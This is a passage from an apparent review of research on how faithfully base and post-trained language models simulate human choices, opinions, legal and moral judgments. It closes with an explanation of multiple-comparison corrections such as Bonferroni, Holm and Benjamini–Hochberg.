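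Which type of model predicts better seems to depend on the history of the game. In the first round, aligned models win in bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), although only the bargaining result is clearly beyond chance. From the second round on, base models win in bargaining (82 to 4), negotiation (56 to 1) and persuasion (31 to 8). Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a bias in aligned models toward norms, meaning how people should act. People facing a single offer often do what a textbook or a sensible adviser would suggest, but after being lied to for five rounds they may retaliate or stop listening, which raters would be less likely to endorse in a model's reply.

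The fall in correlation from 0.42 to 0.08 means that post-training changed predictions by different factors in different situations, so the aligned model no longer predicts well which offers people accept. Overconfidence alone would not produce this result. If post-training had changed every prediction in a game by the same factor, decisions with a higher predicted chance of acceptance would still rank above the others, and the correlation would barely have changed.

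The evidence is weaker for the two cases where aligned models win. On the single-round games, the paper's per-model table lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model, base or aligned. None reaches 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that left 71 eligible pairs. The low correlations are also surprising because human choices correlate at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and the aligned models' predictions correlate with that equilibrium at 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models. Until someone explains the mismatch, the 57 to 14 result is weak support for the theory.

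The lottery correlations are much higher, up to about 0.8, and the aligned models' advantage there is more believable. But among the five Qwen pairs with at least 32 billion parameters, the base model does better in every pair.

Shapira and colleagues report a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that chance alone would produce their headline result. Their binomial test treats the comparisons as independent coin flips, but they are far from independent. Qwen supplies 32 of the 120 pairs, some pairs share a base model, and one pair can count in all four games, so a single effect of Qwen's post-training could produce dozens of wins.

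Counting each family once is a fairer test. The paper reports an advantage for base models in all 23 families, but its tallies for the seven largest include 33 aligned wins, while its overall total has only 22, so the two counts can't come from the same set of comparisons. Its per-pair results also show that aligned models did better in two small families, H2O and Seed-Coder. Even so, if families were independent, base models would lead in 21 of 23 by luck only about three times in 100,000.

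Families are not fully independent either. Meta, for example, built CodeLlama from Llama. The evidence against luck is therefore strong, but much weaker than 10⁻⁴⁰ suggests. Agreement between families also can't show that the result extends to other people or other games, because every model was tested on the same human decisions. Those decisions are also unusual because the people were playing against language models, usually without being told.

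### Small losses across many psychology experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of behavior. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of complete experimental sessions from 208,021 people, with about 26 million responses. The tasks include judging whether a string of letters is a word, learning which slot machine pays best, choosing between gambles and resolving moral dilemmas. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

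Binz and colleagues measured each model's average surprisal at people's responses, using natural logarithms. Lower scores are better, and overconfidence makes the score worse. If 70% of people choose an option, a model that predicts 70/30 averages 0.61, while the tilted prediction of 87.5/12.5 from the earlier example averages 0.72.

Base models did better in almost every direct comparison. Their average advantage, in standard deviations, was 0.11 over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models extended to handle images. These effects are small by the usual conventions but impressively consistent. The gap has also been growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept improving.

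Binz and colleagues also checked whether the aligned models were merely overconfident, in which case their top answer should still match people's responses as often as the base model's does. In the experiments with discrete choices, it matched less often. This agrees with the falling correlations in the repeated games. Both results mean that restoring the lost spread in an aligned model's answers, for example by sampling at a higher temperature (which makes choices more random), would not fully repair the model.

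The gap appeared in every area of psychology, with the largest losses on language tasks and reasoning problems. It appeared even in choices between gambles, where Shapira and colleagues found that aligned models had an advantage. The two studies used different measures, and correlation doesn't penalize overconfidence as a logarithmic score does. They also gave the models different information. Psych-201 transcripts include the person's earlier responses, so the task is usually more like predicting a later round of a game than the first. Base models are trained only to continue documents, so they may be especially good at picking up a person's habits from such a record. Adding details about the person, such as age, nationality and education, helped far less, changing the fit by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

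### Answers that raters disapprove of

In games, the claim that post-training favors approved behavior is inferred from which models predict better. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) tested it more directly, using base and aligned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral. Each prompt describes a person who likes, dislikes or is neutral about a group, such as a Democrat who dislikes Republicans, and stops just before the person gives an opinion of that group. Each of the 12 models completed 450 prompts. GPT-4o coded the 5,400 completions and agreed with human coders about as well as the human coders agreed with each other.

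When aligned and base models completed the same unfinished sentence, about 40% of the aligned models' completions contained a lecture on the attitude described, compared with 1% of the base models'. Some aligned models broke character and thanked the user for being honest. An instruction not to editorialize or respond as an AI assistant reduced this commentary to just under a quarter of completions, but outright refusals became more common.

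Even with that instruction, the aligned models expressed an opinion 13 percentage points less often than the base models. Their completions matched the attitude in the prompt about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the base models. The gap came mainly from the prompts about dislike. A third of all prompts called for a negative opinion, and about a third of the base models' completions contained one, compared with 9% of the aligned models' completions. When the person in the prompt liked the group, the two kinds of model behaved much alike.

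This part of the study measures whether a model stays in role, without comparing its answers to human ones, so a base model could pass and still answer differently from real Democrats. The results show that the tilt from post-training depends on content. An aligned model may work as well as a base model for simulating attitudes toward a popular charity, but it may leave out most of what a researcher simulating prejudice wants to study. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is better for silicon samples in general.

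The five best models on SimBench, all aligned, show a similar weakness. They did very badly on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, often worse than a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training inhibits such answers. But disapproval from raters during post-training is at most part of the explanation. The models did just as badly at predicting how people rate jokes, which those raters have no obvious reason to disapprove of, and GPT-4.1 scored 61.9, far above its average, on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism.

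### Why the studies seem to conflict

The disagreement predates these studies, and Shapira and colleagues and Binz and colleagues both review the earlier comparisons. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that reward training shifted a model's opinions toward those of particular groups. That same year, Hagendorff and colleagues found that human-like reasoning errors had emerged in earlier models but disappeared in ChatGPT. In 2024, Itzhak and colleagues reported that instruction tuning introduced human-like biases that the base models lacked. In 2025, Suh and colleagues found that aligned models were much worse than base models at predicting survey answers without further training.

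Much of the conflict between the studies disappears when they are sorted by how they obtained the prediction. Santurkar et al., Suh et al., Shapira et al. and Binz et al. used token probabilities, and base models predicted better in most of these comparisons. In SimBench, aligned models could state percentages, and they predicted better than base models.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on the same models and questions. The study used 59 questions on economic issues from a Pew Research Center survey, with answers from Americans as a whole and from six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. In one condition, the model repeatedly answered in free text as a single participant, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options. In the other, the model estimated the percentages directly. The table gives the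 average distance between the model's answer shares and the human ones. A guess that gives every option an equal share has a distance of 0.271.

| Model pair | Sampled answers: base | Sampled answers: aligned | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

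The base model does much better in every pair when answers are sampled, but when the models state percentages, the aligned model does better in two pairs and slightly worse in the smallest. Post-training evidently preserves what the model learned about how people divide, since the aligned Olmo 32B can report it, but makes the sampled answers too similar to reproduce that division, even at a high temperature.

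Sampling from base models isn't a good way to estimate human shares either. Their sampled answers were barely closer to the human shares than a uniform guess, and in 10 of 21 comparisons they were no closer. Claude Opus 4.6, an aligned model with no public base version, reached 0.142 by stating percentages. For someone who only needs to know how a population will divide, asking a strong aligned model for its estimate is the better method.

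Base models have a clearer advantage when the goal is to generate simulated answers, as in a simulated interview or a conversation among many simulated people. They also more accurately reproduced which groups think alike. The base models' answers shrank differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the aligned models' answers exaggerated them to about twice their real size. The human coder and the sorting model agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement), so sorting errors add some noise to all the sampled results.

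Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest an explanation for why a model might be able to describe a range of opinion but not produce it: post-training confines the model to a single character, the helpful assistant. On their account, the assistant can use what the model learned in training to give a percentage, but when asked to be a Republican, it gives an assistant's impression of one, which is much the same each time. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training makes all output less varied without any character being involved. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

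Differences in how predictions are obtained don't fully explain the conflicting results. Shapira and colleagues obtained predictions from both kinds of model in the same way, but the kind that predicted better still changed between lotteries and repeated games. Some of the conflict comes from the tasks, and from whether people doing them act as raters would recommend.

### Which stage of training is responsible

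Some developers publish a copy of the model after every stage of training. In tests on these copies, the largest change often comes during supervised tuning on example replies (usually instruction tuning), before the stages that use human preferences. This suggests that the reward formula is not the whole explanation for the narrowing, because if it were, most of the narrowing would happen in the preference stages.

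*The One-Word Census* (2026) sampled answers to requests such as "Pick a word" from several model families. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the diversity of answers fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after supervised tuning, equivalent to going from about 59 equally likely answers to about 5. DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning lowered it only a little further, to 2.15 bits. Part of the drop from supervised tuning comes from the model learning to answer at all, because a base model may continue the prompt with something else. Reading the probabilities of the candidate answers directly avoids this problem and shows a milder change. By this measure, supervised tuning raised the top answer's share from 0.44 to 0.58, which multiplies its odds by about 1.8.

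*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also found that output in story writing narrowed most at the supervised stage. DPO and PPO, the algorithm most often associated with RLHF, each narrowed it further by similar amounts, while a version of DPO run in several rounds preserved some of the breadth. The effects differed between training recipes and model sizes. Evidence on which stage matters most is mixed, as Lyman and colleagues cite work in which RLHF caused a significant drop in diversity.

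Picking words and writing stories test variety, and a model can lose variety without getting worse at stating percentages. SimBench reports scores for one model family, OLMo-2, after each training stage. The final model has had a round of reinforcement learning after DPO.

| OLMo-2 | Base | After supervised tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
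| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

SimBench also changes its method between the base and supervised-tuned models, so the losses at that step are hard to interpret. The later steps all use stated percentages. DPO raised scores by 30 points at 13B and 8.5 at 32B, but lowered them by 8 at 7B. The last stage changed little. A preference-based method that narrows the range of stories a model writes can evidently improve its estimates of other people's opinions, at least if the model is large enough to make good estimates. This evidence covers only three sizes from one model family, so it is suggestive but not enough to justify choosing a model by its training method.

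### Training on human behavior

Post-training can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201, so its training examples are choices people made in experiments rather than replies that raters liked. Binz and colleagues found that, on experiments outside its training set, Centaur predicted people better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). That gain is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning.

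The benefit carries over only partly to SimBench, whose surveys and questionnaires look quite different from laboratory experiments. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur scored 8.5, about halfway between its base model and the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning helps on questions where people agree, while Centaur keeps the base model's ability to represent disagreement.

Oddly, Minitaur, the 8B version of Centaur, scored 14.5, well above the much larger Centaur and both ordinary 8B versions. Its score was within about two points of that of an instruction-tuned model nearly nine times its size.

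## Why these factors do not yet predict which model will do well

Size, post-training and the way a researcher extracts a prediction all affect how well a model simulates people, but nobody has combined them into a rule for choosing a model. Developers change many things at once between models, so the effect of each change is hard to isolate. The ranking of models also depends on the task, the measure and the prompt.

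### Released models differ in too many ways at once

Size can hardly explain the 11-point gap on SimBench between Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B. But their developers, Alibaba and Meta, used different training text and post-training, and released the models at different times. The scores can't show which of these differences is responsible.

Testing more models helps less than their number suggests, because developers tend to reuse data and methods across a family of models. The 45 entries on SimBench all descend from the models of seven developers, so for questions about data and methods the sample size is closer to seven than to 45. Researchers also have at least five possible causes to separate: size, training data, architecture, post-training and release date. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose so little about their models that researchers can't include most of these factors in a regression.

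Even within one family, models of different sizes can differ in other ways. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters on legal interpretation. The 1B and 3B models come from release 3.2 and the 8B models from release 3.1. At 70B, the base model comes from release 3.1 and the instruction-tuned model from release 3.3. If the instruction-tuned 70B model beats the instruction-tuned 8B model, the cause could be its size or Meta's newer post-training.

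*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) used a more balanced design, testing one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from each of five families. Only the two Mistral models consistently resembled each other, whereas every pair would have if family determined behavior. Neither the reasoning models nor the non-reasoning models resembled each other as a group.

### What one change at a time can show

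In a controlled comparison, researchers take one base model, change one thing, and score both versions on the same human data with the same prompt. The two versions have the same size, original training text and developer, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores. Comparing the OLMo-2 copies saved after each training stage comes close to this design, as does comparing Centaur with the Llama model it came from.

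Comparing a model before and after a training change shows what the change did to that model, but the same change can affect another model differently. DPO raised OLMo-2's SimBench score at 13B and 32B and lowered it at 7B. Purushothama and colleagues found even larger reversals when they asked models whether an insurance policy covered a loss in 138 scenarios. A majority of people answered "covered" in 84 of them. Instruction tuning lowered Llama 8B's count from 80 to 0 and raised Gemma 7B's from 39 to 131. The label "instruction-tuned" covers many different training recipes, so it is a poor guide to how a model will change.

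The effect also depends on the task. Training on human choices put Centaur seven points ahead of its base model, Llama, on SimBench. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compared the same two models on moral ratings and found almost no difference. The two models' ratings correlated at 1.00 on familiar scenarios and 0.92 on reworded ones, and Centaur's were no closer to people's. Establishing a general rule would therefore require testing the same change on several unrelated base models and several kinds of task. For closed models, only the developer could run those tests.

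### A correlation of 0.94 from eight models

Someone choosing a model doesn't need to know what causes fidelity if a published test score predicts it. Hu and colleagues looked for such a test by correlating SimBench scores with results on five well-known benchmarks, using the eight models for which they could find reliable results.

Correlations from so few models are very uncertain. Fisher's method for estimating the uncertainty converts the correlation r to

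z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3), or 0.447 for eight models. For MMLU-Pro, z is 1.73, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from 0.85 to 2.61. Converting these limits back to correlations gives 0.69 and 0.99.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with SimBench | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects | 0.94 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
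| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 0.79 | 0.18 to 0.96 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between replies | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 | −0.34 to 0.89 |

Models that score higher on MMLU-Pro very probably score higher on SimBench too, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain. Predictions of SimBench scores from MMLU-Pro will typically be off by about a third of a standard deviation if the true correlation is 0.94, and by nearly three quarters of one if it is 0.69.

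Hu and colleagues conclude that simulation draws more on broad, knowledge-intensive reasoning than on narrow skills such as mathematics. The data only weakly support this contrast, since every row of the table is compatible with a true correlation of 0.8. If the correlations for MMLU-Pro and mathematics came from separate sets of models, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. A proper test would have to account for both correlations coming from the same eight models and being the highest and lowest of five correlations.

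The intervals are also valid only if the eight models are independent, and models from the same developer are not. In a sample that includes both weak and strong models, almost any measure of general ability will correlate with how well the models simulate human judgment. That correlation helps a researcher rule out a weak model, but the harder choice is usually between several strong ones.

On other tasks, general ability is a much worse guide. GPT-4.1, which is practically tied for second place on SimBench, came last of 12 models in Li and colleagues' security and privacy tests. GPT-4.1-Nano, the smallest model in the same series, scored highest on the tests of attitudes. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a misconception. A faithful simulation should give up the misconception only when the teacher's feedback addresses it, but whether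 the feedback addressed it made little difference to any model's behavior. Better problem solvers were more inclined to correct the error and were less faithful as students.

### Rankings change with the task

In SimBench, fidelity varies between tasks. The best models do well on opinion surveys, scoring about 60 on questions from the Pew Research Center. They do worse on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas, and worse still on manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and jokes. GPT-4.1's unusually high score on the right-wing authoritarianism task is based on only 22 questions, and nothing known about the model would have predicted it.

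Hu and colleagues interpret the weaker results on gambles and dilemmas as a gap between values and actions, in which models predict what people say better than what they choose. For gambles, part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. In a regression that adjusts for the model and for how divided people were, predictions are off by about as much on gambles as on the Pew questions. When people are closely divided, a uniform guess does better, so the same error lowers the score more. The small human samples in the gamble data lower the scores further.

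Differences between models on one part of SimBench can disappear on another. When the models predict a whole population, across all 20 datasets, Qwen2.5 72B has an average distance of 0.229 and Llama 3.1 70B has 0.277. When the models predict specific groups in five opinion surveys, their distances are 0.246 and 0.247, so Qwen's 11-point lead comes almost entirely from the first task. OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, is slightly worse than Qwen on whole populations (0.235) but clearly better on groups (0.214).

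The ranking of model families can also change from one benchmark to another. *PSI-Bench* (2026) tested simulated patients with depression, which therapists might use for training. Models based on Llama generally came closest to real patients, followed by Qwen models and then GPT models, whereas on SimBench OpenAI's models beat every Qwen model. On PSI-Bench, the smaller gpt-oss-20b beat gpt-oss-120b, and the software framework that turned a model into a patient mattered more than the choice of model.

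Improvement on one target also does not reliably carry over to another. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested 11 models on four survey-style tasks and found that better predictions of individuals did not reliably lead to better predictions of the population. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that only some models differed significantly from people, and left open what makes a model suitable.

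Hullman and colleagues explain why such results surprise researchers. A person who can define a metaphor can usually recognize one, but models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that people would find easy. A model's training data may also include the text of a published experiment, in which case a good match on that experiment is weak evidence of how the model will do on a new one.

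### Legal judgment

Law is a useful test because courts often need to know what ordinary people think. American judges interpret many contracts and statutes by asking what the words mean to an ordinary speaker of English. In 2024, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over a trampoline.

The insurance scenarios that Purushothama and colleagues used come with answers from more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 per scenario. In one, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers water damage from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 85 percentage points higher than "not covered".

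Purushothama and colleagues put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings reversed the order of "yes" and "no", while others added a negation or asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers measured how much of the variation in people's answers each model's token probabilities explained (R²). With its best wording, GPT-4 reached 0.60 and the instruction-tuned Llama 70B reached 0.52. No other model exceeded 0.27 with any wording.

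Reporting each model's best wording favors the models, because finding that wording requires the human answers, which a judge wouldn't have. Luck doesn't explain the top two results, since the best of nine useless wordings would typically reach an R² of only about 0.02 on 138 scenarios. But the Llama result depends heavily on the wording. With one wording, the relationship ran backwards: the more the model leaned toward "covered", the fewer people did. R² doesn't show this because it is the same in both directions. For three of the smaller models, even the wording with the highest R² has a backward relationship.

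Many of the models gave nearly the same answer whatever the scenario. With the plain yes-or-no wording, six of the 15 each gave the same verdict in at least 92% of the scenarios. With a cutoff fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 identified the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

The study is a harsh test in some respects. Some wordings contain double negatives that confuse people too, and token probabilities are a weak way to get predictions from aligned models. None of the 15 models is newer than late 2024. Still, the study shows that a model validated with one wording may fail with another that means the same thing.

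In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) used newer models and a different legal concept. They asked people and 26 models what amount would be reasonable for each of 25 things, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About 250 people answered this version of the survey, and each model answered every question 20 times.

The models' typical answers were often close to people's. The median for a traffic stop was 12 minutes among people and 15 among models. Some gaps were large, although Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well and that no typical answer is wildly off. The median acceptable detention of an immigrant before deportation was 10 days for people and 90 for models. The median share of profits that a car manufacturer should spend on extra safety features was 15% for people and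 5% for models.

The spread of the models' answers differed significantly from that of the human answers on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were too similar to each other. Nearly all the models gave the landlord 24 hours. At least half put a reasonable price for a permit to demonstrate in a park at exactly $50, while half of the human answers were $75 or more away from the human median. A jury of models that agree this closely would replace a flexible standard with a fixed rule.

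Patel and colleagues pooled the answers of all 26 models, so their study can't show which model came closest to people. Pooling also makes the spread of answers hard to interpret. The models' answers on immigrant detention varied far more than people's, but each model may have repeated its own number. The significance tests treat about 500 model answers per question as independent, although they come from only 26 models, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

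### The dispute over reworded moral scenarios

In an early result, GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, but researchers dispute what such a match means. Schröder and colleagues suspected that it depended on familiar text. They slightly reworded 30 of the original scenarios to change their meaning, then collected new ratings from 374 people on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

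In one original scenario, someone cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him"; in the new version, he does it "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. In another scenario, a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to free rightfully convicted prisoners. People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 3.8.

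The four models' correlations with people fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the reworded ones. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, Centaur's by 1.25, Llama's by 1.18, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Any two models' ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated at 0.71 or more, so the models agreed with each other better than with people, although Schröder and colleagues stress that the models reacted differently from one another. Llama had the highest correlation with people and GPT-3.5 the lowest, but 30 scenarios are too few to rank the two with confidence.

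Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that many of the new scenarios were confusing. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. They reworded 72 scenarios themselves, changing features such as the harm done or the person's intention, and collected ratings from 727 people. The ratings of four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95 on these reworded scenarios, only slightly lower than on the originals.

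Dillion and colleagues also tested whether confusion explains the earlier failures. On the scenarios from Schröder and colleagues, rewording increased the models' average error by 1.08 points. The increase shrank to 0.63 after adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario, and to 0.44 after also adjusting for how much their ratings varied. The last figure is no longer statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no remaining increase and with the full original increase.

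The reply shows that models can handle many new scenarios if the scenarios are clear, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. Noise in the human averages is too small to explain the worst failures. With roughly 190 people rating each version, the average for the shaved elder is uncertain by less than 0.2 points, while GPT-4o-mini missed it by more than four points. The sentence about rightfully convicted prisoners is also clear. A better test of whether models rely on familiar text would use rewordings that are tiny and easy to understand.

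In their reply, Dillion and colleagues also address the complaint that models give too narrow a range of answers. They compared sampling 500 answers with asking for the share of people who would choose each rating, or for the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings. The direct requests generally worked better, but the best request depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when asked for shares, while GPT-3.5 did poorly with shares and best with a mean and standard deviation. Qwen3 32B returned usable shares for only 81 of 144 scenarios. A test that uses one prompt for every model will therefore rank some of them too low because the format doesn't suit them.

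Which model does best can also depend on the measure. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people's average moral ratings, but Qwen3 32B had the smallest squared error (0.57, compared with 1.00 for GPT-5). On questions about family values in 32 countries, GPT-4.1 had a higher correlation than Llama 3.3 70B (0.60 vs. 0.50) but also a larger squared error (0.43 vs. 0.34).

Asking models how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5's stated confidence in its moral ratings was unrelated to its error, and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when it was more wrong. GPT-5 was much better at predicting which scenarios would confuse people, with a correlation of 0.81. Such predictions could help researchers improve their questions before a study.

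### The same verdict with different motives

A model can also match people's moral verdicts without matching the judgments that go with them. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a scenario in which a physician learns of billing fraud and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two samples of people, 867 in all, had rated the physician's character and motives on a six-point scale, and five models did the same. The table shows how much average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent. Its human figures come from the smaller sample.

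| Rater | Moral character | Wish to help others | Wish to harm a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, but they did not see the act as kinder, and they suspected more hostility. Every model rated the physician who reported it as more eager to help others, and no model raised its hostility rating as much as people did.

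A different model comes closest to people in each column: DeepSeek-V3 on character, Llama on the wish to help and Gemini on the wish to harm. Llama's result means little, because its ratings hardly varied on any measure. It rated the silent physician and the one who went to a newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08), yet its character ratings across the four versions of the story correlated with people's at 0.92.

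Wu and Dreher write that the difference in motives may come from training data, post-training, how the models interpret the prompt or how they use the rating scale. Their five models come from four developers and differ in many ways at once, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

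## How testing many models produces matches by chance

When researchers test many models against the same human data, some will fit by luck. Statisticians have long known how to allow for this, but few people who test language models do so. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

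### Four different claims

A researcher who has scored 20 models against the same human ratings might draw any of these conclusions:

- Some language model matches people.
- These particular models match people.
- Model A matches people better than model B.
- The best model is this good.

"Some model matches people" is true if at least one of the 20 models really does, even if the researcher can't tell which. A list of particular models that match people is wrong if it includes even one that matched only by chance. "A beats B" can be true even if both models are poor. "The best model is this good" is an estimate that no significance test can support, because luck usually raises the top score even when the model is good. Only new human data can correct the estimate.

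### How false matches add up

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that a model's output has no relation to people's answers. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually accept a result when the p-value is at most 0.05, so a model whose output has no relation to people's answers still passes the test (a false positive) 5% of the time.

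The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. If all the null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, then for m tests at level α

family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^m

At the 5% level, this gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive for 20 models and a 90% chance for 45, the number of entries in the SimBench ranking. Running 20 models on five tasks makes 100 tests, which raises the chance above 99%. The average number of false positives is m × α, which is one for 20 tests and five for 100.

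The formula overstates the risk when tests overlap. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of 2,000 runs, which is below the 26% the formula gives but still almost four times the intended 5%.

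### Twenty models with no relation to people

Suppose people have rated 50 scenarios, and 20 models produce ratings that are independent of the human ratings and of each other. Each model's correlation with the human ratings will vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √49, or about 0.14. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model will typically have a correlation of about 0.27.

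If the researcher reports only that model, the result looks real. In a one-sided test of a single model on 50 scenarios, a correlation of about 0.24 is significant at the 5% level, and 0.27 gives a p-value of about 0.03. But among 20 useless models, the best one will reach 0.27 about 45% of the time. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, the researcher has to test each model at 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, which requires a correlation of about 0.39.

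Luck on this scale can't explain the correlations above 0.9 that several models reached on hundreds of moral scenarios. Luck matters more when the human data contain few items. Llama's correlation of 0.92 in Wu and Dreher's study of billing fraud was calculated from only four versions of one story. With four items and normally distributed ratings, a rater whose answers are unrelated to the human ratings is equally likely to get any correlation between −1 and 1. One such rater has a 4% chance of reaching 0.92, and the chance that at least one of five does so is about 18%.

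### Four ways to correct for the number of tests

Suppose ten models produce the p-values .001, .004, .012, .019, .03, .045, .2, .4, .6 and .8. Without correction, six pass at the 5% level. The table shows the cutoff that each of four standard corrections sets for the six smallest p-values, with the accepted ones in bold.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
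|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .001 | **.0050** | **.0050** | **.0050** | **.0017** |
| 2 | .004 | **.0050** | **.0056** | **.0100** | .0034 |
| 3 | .012 | .0050 | .0063 | **.0150** | .0051 |
| 4 | .019 | .0050 | .0071 | **.0200** | .0068 |
| 5 | .030 | .0050 | .0083 | .0250 | .0085 |
| 6 | .045 | .0050 | .0100 | .0300 | .0102 |
| Accepted | | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the significance threshold for every p-value. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, no matter how the tests depend on each other.

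The Holm correction gives the same guarantee with a less strict rule. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 10, the next with 0.05 ÷ 9, then 0.05 ÷ 8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the same two models pass under Holm and Bonferroni. If the third p-value had been .006 instead of .012, it would have passed under Holm but not under Bonferroni. Holm never lets fewer results pass than Bonferroni does, so Bonferroni's only advantage is that it is simpler.

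Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. The cutoff for the i-th smallest p-value is i × 0.05 ÷ 10. The method finds the largest p-value that meets its cutoff, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values positive. Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which lead to the same decision. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) applies the method to tests of language models' preferences. Its formula adjusts the fourth p-value here from .019 to .019 × 10 ÷ 4 = .0475, just under 0.05.

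The 5% is the average share of accepted results that are false over many repetitions of the whole battery, counting a battery with no accepted results as zero. More than 5% of any particular list may therefore be false. If no model's judgments were related to people's, every accepted result would be false, and the method would still accept at least one result in up to 5% of batteries.

Statisticians have proved that Benjamini–Hochberg works for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, such as when a lucky human sample raises all the models' scores together. Benjamini–Yekutieli works under any dependence. It divides the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoffs by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests. In this example, that makes it stricter than Bonferroni, even though it provides the weaker guarantee.

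### Which correction suits which claim

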